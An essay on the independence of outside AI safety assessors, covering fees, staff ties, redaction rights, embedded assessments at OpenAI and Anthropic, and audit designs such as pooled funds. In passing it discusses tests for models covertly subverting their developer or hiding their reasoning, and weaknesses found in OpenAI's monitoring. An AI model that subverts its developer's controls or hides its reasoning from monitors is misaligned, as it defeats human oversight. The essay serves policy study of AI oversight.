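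Vals faces pressure from shareholders, which METR does not. Investors who valued Vals at $400 million will want that value to grow, which could make it reluctant to offend a developer that might become a large customer. If any of them also own shares in a developer whose models Vals tests, they gain when that developer does well. Vals could partly address this by publishing what share of its revenue comes from developers and which of its investors own stakes in them.

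The best argument for charging is that demand for assessments may soon exceed what donors will fund. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, as saying that evaluators need "a viable business model". If donors paid for all the outside assessments that the White House accord encourages, donations would cover a routine business cost for some of the richest companies in the world.

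METR's policy still looks better for assessing loss of control, where a few developers would pay most of the fees and the verdict depends heavily on judgement. Apollo's policy is easier to accept for tests with settled methods and many possible clients, because other evaluators can repeat those tests and are more likely to expose a lenient result. In principle, a pooled fund could let developers pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator.

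### Staff who move between assessors and developers

Assessors and developers want to hire the same people. METR advertises "base salaries competitive with top AI labs", but developers can also offer shares, which a non-profit like METR can't. Barnes wrote that fundraising limits METR's recruiting, especially given how fast pay at AI companies has risen. Donations therefore also affect METR's independence indirectly, because an assessor that can't pay its researchers well is likely to lose them to the companies it assesses.

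Staff move in both directions between developers and evaluators. Paul Christiano and Collin Burns, for example, worked at developers before they joined the American government's testing centre. Someone who has worked at a developer knows where problems are likely to be, but may also be reluctant to embarrass former colleagues. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer later may avoid making enemies there, or may try to impress the company by finding a serious flaw.

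A cooling-off period would reduce both temptations by barring people from assessing a company they recently left or joining one they recently assessed. But the drawbacks would be large in such a small field. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, said that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

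METR's ties to developers include friendships as well as past jobs. According to NPR, METR disclosed that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Some people directly involved in the project in question had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. METR recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that balances "required skills and potential bias". The policy is sensible if METR replaces people when the bias is serious, but readers can't tell from the disclosure alone how often that happens.

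If assessors cut these ties completely, they could miss things that the company's official answers leave out. But informal contact can be risky for employees. In October 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI had fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said that it remained committed to working with independent safety organisations. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If employees stop talking to assessors, the assessors have to rely more on what management chooses to tell them.

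### Shares held by former employees

Shares can give a former employee a financial interest in a developer for years. Suppose a researcher leaves a developer with $2 million of its shares and joins an assessor. If a critical report delayed a release and lowered the share price by 5%, she would lose $100,000. She might be honest and still look a little harder for reasons to think the model is safe. Under Apollo's rule, she couldn't work on that evaluation.

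The rule as published does not clearly cover shares in a competitor. If the same researcher assessed a rival of her former employer, a harsh report could make her richer, so she would be biased against the rival. An assessor could extend the rule to shares in any frontier developer. Extending it much further would be impractical because many pension funds hold shares in the large technology companies, so hardly anyone would be free to assess anything.

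Recusal works better for junior staff than for senior staff. If the head of an assessment organisation owns shares in a developer, she can stay out of the evaluation, but the people doing it still depend on her for promotion. In a small organisation, recusal may remove the only person who understands the method. Selling the shares would solve both problems, but owners of private company shares often can't sell when they want to.

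An assessor could therefore require senior staff to sell such shares before they join, or as soon as they can, and keep them away from all decisions about that developer until they have sold. For other staff, recusal is probably enough if the assessor also states in each report how many people it excluded and whether it had to let anyone with shares take part.

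## Control over access and publication

An assessor that takes no fees from a developer and employs nobody who holds its shares still needs the developer's permission to see anything that isn't public. The developer can therefore influence the result without any financial tie to the assessor. In the biological example, the developer could ask the assessor to check the scoring of the hundred questions but not the filter. It could hand over the model only five days before release. If the assessor noted in its draft report that none of the questions included a photograph, the developer could strike out the sentence as confidential.

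A developer can give an evaluator broad access and still control what the evaluator publishes. When METR tests a downloadable model such as DeepSeek's, it can publish what it likes, but it learns nothing about how the company trained the model or uses it internally. To see internal records, METR has to sign an agreement, which usually specifies who decides what can be made public.

### Reports that needed OpenAI's approval

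METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. OpenAI asked for one material change, the removal of a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, because it considers its drafts confidential. METR had mentioned the differences when discussing whether OpenAI had set clear criteria for calling a model dangerous. METR removed the reference and says that its conclusions stayed the same, as they had when its report on GPT-5 went through a similar process.

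The deletion was small, but it concerned the one urgent recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed. Readers can still learn that METR found the criteria unclear, but not how OpenAI's text on the subject changed after METR's advice. Comparing a draft with the final version is the most direct way to show what an adviser achieved, and readers can't do that when a company keeps its drafts secret.

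OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had good access, including a version of the model without the usual safeguards and the model's unedited chain of thought. METR and OpenAI informally agreed that the review would look for confidential material and would not judge METR's conclusions. METR reports that it changed no conclusions and did not soften its tone. But it warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

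OpenAI's right to block METR's conclusions matters even if OpenAI never uses it. METR was partly reassured by confidential information that OpenAI gave it about incidents. OpenAI could have blocked METR's conclusion whether that information was reassuring or alarming, but it had a motive to do so only if it was alarming. Readers should therefore give the reassuring conclusion somewhat less weight, even if METR reached it honestly.

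METR rightly thinks it very reasonable for developers to check such reports for secrets, which a lawyer or an engineer can do. It is less clear why communications staff should have to approve the text, since their job is to protect the company's reputation.

### Leaving without a trace

METR obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models. They also gave it non-public information about how their staff used AI, how they monitored it and how fast their models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report within those limits.

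None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements. But the companies could leave silently at any time before approving the release of their information.

A made-up case shows how silent exits can distort a report. Ten companies join, and three of them have weak monitoring. Two of those three read their private reports and leave. The public report then covers eight companies and finds weak monitoring in one, or 12.5%. Every sentence in it could be accurate, yet it would understate the 30% rate among the ten that joined.

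METR's pilot included four of the largest developers, so letting companies leave without being named probably did not distort it much, though readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. The option can affect a report even if nobody uses it, because an assessor that could lose a quarter of its participants has a reason not to provoke them. METR lists the silent exit among the choices influenced by its need for good relationships. It may have had to offer a similar option to get a first exercise started. A smaller concession would have been to let companies leave but publish the names of all that had joined.

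The companies could redact or anonymise any of their own non-public information. METR noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admits was subjective. Some unmarked redactions removed details that supported its main claims. Such redactions can make an assessor's warnings look less well supported than they are.

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had to approve, came out the following month. The companies had waived their right of approval for one exercise, but this did not become the general rule.

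### Short visits to OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in on OpenAI's premises. They had two days at first, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI denies the allegations.)

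Even if all three had worked eight hours on each of the six days, they would have had about seven minutes on site for each of the roughly 1,200 agents that had joined the shared message board. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said have significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. With more time, the three could have checked more of the AI agents' work, though they still could not have read everything.

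OpenAI extended the visit, which a company determined to hide something might have refused to do. But investigators who have to ask the company for each extra day have a reason to be agreeable.

METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher each. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

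METR and Redwood found several weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its safeguards in production, but neither group had verified this.

Keeping most of those 61 pages private is reasonable because they could help someone get around the monitoring. But OpenAI could also redact the summary, and the two organisations could not independently disclose what it had redacted. It is hard to see what this restriction protected, because an attacker gains nothing from knowing that a passage is missing. Both organisations expect future evaluations to be more open.

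*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 22 September the company published seven principles for outside assessors, which include giving it time to fix problems before findings are published. Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw, but less sense for a criticism of the company's judgement. If an assessor concluded that a threshold of 55 was too high, an attacker would have nothing to exploit, and a delay would mainly help the company prepare its reply.

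### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment at Anthropic ran from 12 August, the day after the pilot at OpenAI ended, to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staff involved at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

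Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to give its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

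Readers can examine part of the argument. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. METR estimated that this score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A reader who thinks 1.4 is the better figure can argue for it using the published numbers.

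Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration of AI R&D, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so the public cannot check it. This is a serious gap for a regulator, who probably cares more about whether progress will speed up further than about the past year. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, but the public has only METR's interpretation and cannot form its own.

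Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he called the material commercially sensitive. He also argued that explaining what drove the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

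Anthropic let METR publish a finding that fits poorly with its chief executive's calls for the industry to slow down. This is some evidence that Anthropic was not redacting to protect its image. But it was preparing to sell shares on the stock market at the time, and investors may like to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before.

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report, published on the same day, is better evidence. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the same redaction rights over this text, but the criticism still appeared. METR also says it describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

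Anthropic's concern about helping its rivals is a reason to withhold the evidence from the public, but not a reason to show it only to METR. Anthropic could let a government institute read the redacted parts and confirm that METR's account of them is accurate. STREAM handles dangerous details of biological tests this way.

### The September pledges

McCandlish distinguished METR's assessment, which originated earlier in the year, from a pledge Anthropic made on 12 September, while METR was at work there. Anthropic pledged to take in *embedded assessors*, outsiders who work inside a developer for a period with access to its internal systems or staff, and to give them the same level of access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic then announced its arrangement with Accenture, and on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

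OpenAI had let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Its *strengthening safety with external testing* describes this as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods. Those tests took place shortly before a release. The new assessments focus on how models behave during training and internal use.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models (checkpoints). Each assessor's access depends on its task. The table also draws on Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

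| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Agreed models, periods and questions, and staff whom OpenAI has authorised |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | One training run at first, with the terms for monitoring still under discussion |
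| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are adequate, and in 2027 how it uses them to decide on releases | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

(In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.)

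METR will set its own priorities within the run and design its own experiments, which is much more freedom than it had with gpt-oss. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its version was "less expansive" than METR's October proposal for such assessments. If the worst behaviour occurred in a smaller run, METR would not see it in this phase.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. OpenAI lists it among its assessors, but it is mostly an adviser, since its main task is to help OpenAI find and fix problems during training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and was turned down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it would still be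 a poor choice to judge the safety of training it had helped to debug.

### Apollo's terms

Apollo has published the most detail about its agreement. Six of its researchers will work within OpenAI for four months and assess four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the rules and controls that its developer has set:

- Training did not give models an incentive for it.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
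- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

For the first claim, Apollo will see code, training data and reinforcement learning records, including the models' reasoning and rewards, where available. It can also query checkpoints. This access could make a large difference, because an assessor who can see the rewards and reasoning can look directly for signs that training put pressure on a model's chain of thought. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, METR had to ask the company whether this had happened.

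Apollo could truthfully confirm the third claim for an agreed period in which nothing went wrong, but a careless reader might think the confirmation covers every model OpenAI has used. To guard against this, Apollo plans to state the limitations of its work in both reports, including any questions it could not assess.

OpenAI may withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is valuable but hard to enforce, because an unfavourable document may also be commercially sensitive. Suppose a training log shows a model learning to hide its reasoning and also reveals a new training method. OpenAI could withhold the log to protect the method without breaking its promise.

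OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information from the published text, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction simply because it dislikes a finding. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how well readers can assess them. These terms are clearer than most of those METR has worked under.

| Engagement | Developer's power over the text | What the assessor may tell readers |
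|---|---|---|
| METR on gpt-oss | OpenAI had to approve it | METR disclosed the one material edit |
| *Frontier Risk Report* | Companies could redact their own information but not approve the report | METR noted redactions that it judged highly relevant |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI had to approve it | METR disclosed OpenAI's right to block some conclusions |
| Monitoring pilot at OpenAI | OpenAI could redact the public summary | METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions |
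| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic could redact anything non-public | Whether it did, and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information | How redactions affect the conclusions |

The terms have not improved steadily. METR got its weakest right to tell readers about redactions in the summer of 2026, after the *Frontier Risk Report*, and got a much stronger one at Anthropic within weeks. Assessors seem to get whatever they can negotiate each time, so readers have to check each report's terms.

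Apollo's pilot is also short. The company calls it an ambitious first step towards broader access, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and OpenAI will decide whether to go further. Apollo may therefore be finishing its second report while it hopes for a new agreement.

### Talking to employees

Apollo may interview only employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

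A hypothetical example shows how much it matters who chooses the interviewees. Suppose five of a hundred researchers know about a problem, and an assessor interviews fifteen of the hundred. If the assessor picks them at random, there is about a 56% chance that at least one of them knows. If the company picks them, the chance could be anything from zero to 100%, because an honest company might put the five forward and a dishonest one would leave them out. The assessor can't tell whether the company is honest, because it doesn't know who the five are.

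Even when an interview is authorised, Apollo may use or publish what the employee says only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for two weeks, Apollo can look for the gap in the records it has or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

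One argument for this procedure is that employees can be mistaken or have incomplete information. The right to report a refusal also gives OpenAI a reason to answer. But OpenAI may become more cautious about what it confirms, because a formal statement to an assessor could become evidence in a lawsuit. ITPro reports that California sued the company in the week of the announcement, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a loss of control.

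Through the procedure, OpenAI also learns what someone has said. With a short list of authorised employees, managers may be able to guess who said it, and recent events give staff reason to worry about that. OpenAI fired three people in October. Two of them, Balesni and Korbak, attributed this to their contact with outside evaluators, while the company cited its rules on sensitive information.

The two accounts could describe the same conduct, since an employee who tells an evaluator something confidential without permission has broken the rules by communicating with an evaluator. Outsiders would need to know what the employees said and were allowed to say to judge whether OpenAI enforced an ordinary rule or punished people for being frank. Clear written rules about what employees may tell an evaluator would protect both the employees and the company, which could otherwise be suspected of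 inventing a breach when it dislikes a conversation.

### How far OpenAI fell short

Critics compared the agreements with Altman's promise of "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thought interviews were important because employees tell outsiders what they are missing.

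Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. Background checks are reasonable for people who will see a company's most sensitive systems, but OpenAI could also use this power to exclude a former employee who knows where to look for problems.

METR had written in October that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. This standard is more useful than "employee-like", because employees differ greatly in what they can see. OpenAI's promise of source code and checkpoints partly meets it, but its restrictions on staff and its power to withhold information fall short.

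OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded assessments yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims.

The reply explains why a first attempt might be modest, but Altman had made his promise without waiting for any standards. OpenAI now says that the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz accepts this as plausible but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He still welcomes the assessments, since nobody forced OpenAI to arrange them.

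He seems right on both counts. In December 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access of ordinary users, so these agreements are a large improvement, but they are not what Altman promised. The biggest difference is that an employee can come across things by accident. An employee reading Slack might find a complaint about a failed test that no manager thought to mention, whereas an assessor that has to agree on its questions in advance mostly finds what it already knew to ask about.

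In another way, "employee-level" access would be too little, because employees normally can't publish what they find, while Apollo can, within limits. An assessor that could read every document but say nothing in public would be very useful to OpenAI but to almost no one else.

### Which limits are reasonable

Developers have good reasons to keep the details of how they train their models secret. Those details are valuable to competitors, and McCandlish worries that publishing them would speed up the whole industry, which is a safety concern as well as a commercial one. An assessor that stored confidential data from several developers would also be an attractive target for thieves.

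Reuters reported in October that companies also fear evaluators will take what they learn to a rival. The fear is plausible because the field is so small. METR went from OpenAI to Anthropic within a day in August, and was back in talks with OpenAI by the autumn. Even if it sends different people to each company, they are colleagues. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which could keep an assessor's staff away from competitors for a time. But people who have worked at only one company cannot compare it with others.

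These reasons justify requiring assessors to work on the company's devices and premises, and letting the company remove trade secrets from a report. They are a weaker justification for withholding documents from assessors who already work under those conditions, since those assessors can take away only what they remember. They do not justify letting a company withdraw from an assessment or redact a report without disclosing that it did so, because the fact of a withdrawal or redaction is not a trade secret.

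OpenAI has also published a protocol for settling disputes with its assessors. How well any such procedure works depends on the person who decides. If Apollo believes that OpenAI is withholding a log because it is embarrassing, and OpenAI says that it is protecting a training method, someone other than the manager whose work the log describes should read it.

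## Ways to separate advisers from auditors

OpenAI chose Apollo, agreed on its questions and will decide whether to invite it back. A neutral referee could settle an argument between them over a withheld log, but wouldn't change that arrangement. Proposals for more independent audits would mostly change who chooses the assessor, who pays it or who receives its findings.

In the biological example, the developer controls all three. It can hire the organisation that told it to test failed experiments, pay it, and read the report before deciding what to show anyone else. Taking away one of these powers doesn't necessarily separate advisers from auditors. A developer barred from hiring its former adviser can still pick the most lenient of the other assessors, and a regulator that chooses the assessor may unknowingly pick the former adviser.

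### Restricting advice and job moves

The simplest design lets the developer choose its auditor but limits which firms are eligible. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep auditing strictly separate from other services such as consulting, much as Sarbanes-Oxley requires in finance, and to avoid depending heavily on any one client. These two rules can conflict. An audit firm can more easily keep each client's share of its income small if it also does other work, but if that work is advising AI developers, the firm becomes ineligible for more audits.

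A ban on auditing former clients also needs a time limit and a definition of advice. Suppose only four organisations can assess loss of control, and a developer takes advice from a different one each year. If the ban is permanent, none of them can audit the developer after four years. A developer could even ask the strictest assessor for a little advice in order to disqualify it.

A sensible ban would therefore cover only substantial advice on the same matter, such as drafting a threshold or building a test, and would expire after a few years. Outsiders would also need to know who has advised whom. Brundage and colleagues suggest public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, and these registers could also list past advice.

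Cooling-off periods apply the same idea to people. Brundage and colleagues want them for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors, but accept that long periods might exclude too many experts. As a compromise, a recent employee of an AI company could do a narrow technical task on an audit while someone else leads it. The lead auditor should not directly own shares in the company.

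An audit firm could get round this by appointing a lead who leaves all the work to the former employee. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. OpenAI has cooling-off rules for its own assessors, but it wrote those rules and can change them.

### What each level of access allows an auditor to conclude

An auditor with no ties to the developer can still be wrong if it has too little information. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how far they can rely on an audit's conclusions. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

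| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What the auditor could conclude | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of the model and a few internal documents | Standard tests of this system revealed no dangerous ability | Abilities that are hard to elicit, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
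| 2, moderate | Several months, $1 million or more | Samples of training logs, full safety documents, staff from several departments | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models, all relevant staff, continuous monitoring | The company had no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties |
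| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At level 1, an auditor of the biological case could ask the model its own questions, but would mostly rely on the developer's account of the training. At level 2, it could rerun some of the developer's hundred questions, check that the model it tested is the one on sale, and read the records of the decision to release it. At level 3, it could also look for versions of the model that the developer had not mentioned. At level 4, it would also check the hardware, on the assumption that the developer might be lying.

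The levels get broader as well as deeper because an auditor can be right about one part of a company and wrong about the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*. For example, an auditor might correctly find that the filter on the public product works, while one large customer has a version without it. The developer might loosen the filter a week after the audit, or a thief might copy the model's weights and run the model without the filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to list the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change.

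They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they expected level 2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

Apollo's access at OpenAI has improved faster than its independence. Their agreement has several features of level 2, such as its length and Apollo's access to training records. But OpenAI controls the interviews, and level 2 also requires accredited auditors, which do not exist yet.

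Brundage and colleagues also make the independence rules stricter at each level. Level 1 requires little more than standard disclosure of conflicts of interest. Level 2 adds cooling-off periods, income from a range of sources and published terms. Level 3 is the first to require that payment come from someone other than the audited company.

This order makes sense for money, since a developer's fees are difficult to replace and people rely less on a level 1 finding. It makes less sense for past advice, because a level 1 auditor has the least evidence and fills the gaps with judgement, where a former adviser's bias would do the most damage. A ban on auditing one's own advice is also much cheaper than a new payment system, so it could apply from level 1 wherever another qualified assessor is available.

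### Overseeing and licensing auditors

Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the work of American companies' auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit for AI. A government would approve its standards, but the non-profit could compete for experts by paying more than a government does. It would inspect audits, withdraw accreditation from bad auditors, and fine them or refer serious cases for enforcement.

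The developer could still choose and pay its auditor under this design. But at the higher levels the overseer would receive the unredacted report, and a lenient auditor would risk losing its right to work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the overseer could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. The overseer could also decide whether an assessor's past advice was substantial enough to disqualify it, which would be better than leaving the decision to the assessor or its client.

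The overseer might itself become too close to the people it supervises. Brundage and colleagues want many of its board members to come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and would let several governments appoint and remove them. They also want the overseer to have several sources of funding.

Staff would be harder to find. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety evaluation. If an overseer hired twenty of the best, there would be fewer good audits, and its new staff would inspect their former colleagues. Without people of that quality, it could check little more than the paperwork. An overseer could start with jobs that need fewer specialists, such as publishing contract terms and keeping a register of who has advised whom.

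An accreditation programme would address a different problem, that a developer might choose an incompetent auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and further qualifications in fields such as biosecurity. They also want to recruit academics, who have many of the necessary skills. People without accreditation could still do limited technical tasks, so a virologist could check the hundred questions without training as an auditor.

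Accreditation would not stop a developer from choosing the most lenient qualified auditor. It could also reduce competition if existing assessors decided who qualifies. Registration, which only requires auditors to give their names and disclose certain facts, excludes fewer people but gives clients less information about auditors' competence.

Auditors may also need legal protection. A developer whose share price falls after a critical audit could sue, and most auditors have far less money than the companies they examine. Brundage and colleagues recommend protection for work done in good faith, but warn against protection so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm.

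### A pooled fund

A larger change would stop developers from choosing their assessors and paying them directly. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. A developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at about $10 million to $50 million for each leading company, roughly what large American companies pay their financial auditors. At the costs Brundage and colleagues estimate, even $10 million could pay for up to ten level 2 audits.

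An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors and approve methods. Assessors would have to stop working with a company after a set period, as auditors of listed companies in the United Kingdom do. They would also have a protected way to report interference.

Koivula and Tlaie compare their plan with the German inspection associations known as TÜV. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person. A qualified technician could have found the fault, but regular inspections were not yet common. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it became the first TÜV. The associations now inspect products ranging from cars to medical devices.

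The story shows that businesses can set up inspections without waiting for a law. It gives less support to a fund that keeps companies away from their inspectors, because the entrepreneurs founded their own inspection body. They also had good reason to want honest inspections, since their association insured the boilers and a missed fault could cost it money. By contrast, an AI developer would not bear most of the cost of a pandemic. Koivula and Tlaie accept that AI risks are harder to insure because they are systemic and global, and they want strong liability laws to give developers a similar incentive.

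The formula for contributions also has a gap. A developer that rents its computing power may have little capital spending of its own, even if it trains some of the most capable models. A charge on total spending on computing power would be fairer.

Whoever controls the fund could influence every audit in the industry. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, to convene the fund's founding members and provide its initial funding. This would get the fund started quickly, but developers should not also choose its managers. And if the fund's experts all prefer one method of assessing loss of control, every developer's auditor may miss the same thing.

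A fund would make it easy to exclude former advisers, because one body would appoint every assessor and could ask all candidates about past work. It would have to ask about unpaid work too. METR takes no fees from developers, so in its case the fund would change who chooses the assessor much more than it would change the assessor's financial interests.

Money could also come from insurers, business customers or a levy that a regulator administers. Brundage and colleagues list all three and think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention because both want accurate results. But they don't recommend a particular model because there is little evidence on how well any of them works. They wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

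### The experiment in Gujarat

The most useful evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Polluting plants there had to choose and pay private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly selected 233 for a new system and left the others under the old one.

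Plants in the new system could not choose their auditors, who were assigned at random. Each auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the old incentives had caused much of the dishonesty.

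The plants in the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator punished extreme violations most severely. The important result for AI is that more accurate reports led to lower emissions.

The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. This matters because some would be much easier to adopt in AI auditing than others.

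Central payment would be the easiest to copy, because a fund can pay assessors however few there are. Random assignment needs enough qualified assessors to choose from. Suppose three organisations can assess loss of control, and one of them has advised the developer. The developer then has a 50% chance of getting the same auditor two years running, and needs to stay on good terms with only two organisations. With twenty qualified assessors, the chance would be 5%. Random assignment is therefore better suited to biological and cybersecurity tests, which more organisations can run, than to tests for loss of control.

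Repeat checks would work well for some parts of an AI audit. A second team could ask the same version of the model the hundred questions and see whether it still scores about 62. But nobody can go back and measure whether a risk was "very low" the way the engineers in Gujarat could measure smoke. Two honest assessors might disagree, so a bonus for matching the second opinion would mainly reward guessing what others think.

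Checks also deter auditors less because there are few AI audits. Suppose the overseer checks one result in five at random. An auditor that falsifies ten results has an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked, compared with 36% for an auditor that falsifies two. An overseer should therefore recheck many individual results within each audit, such as test scores and log entries, instead of occasionally repeating a whole audit.

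The experiment would also be hard to repeat with AI developers. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a trial that assigned half of them to a new system would be too small to show whether it worked. Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants that auditors caught breaking the rules. A truthful audit of an AI developer will do much less good if no authority can act on it.

### Assessment by governments

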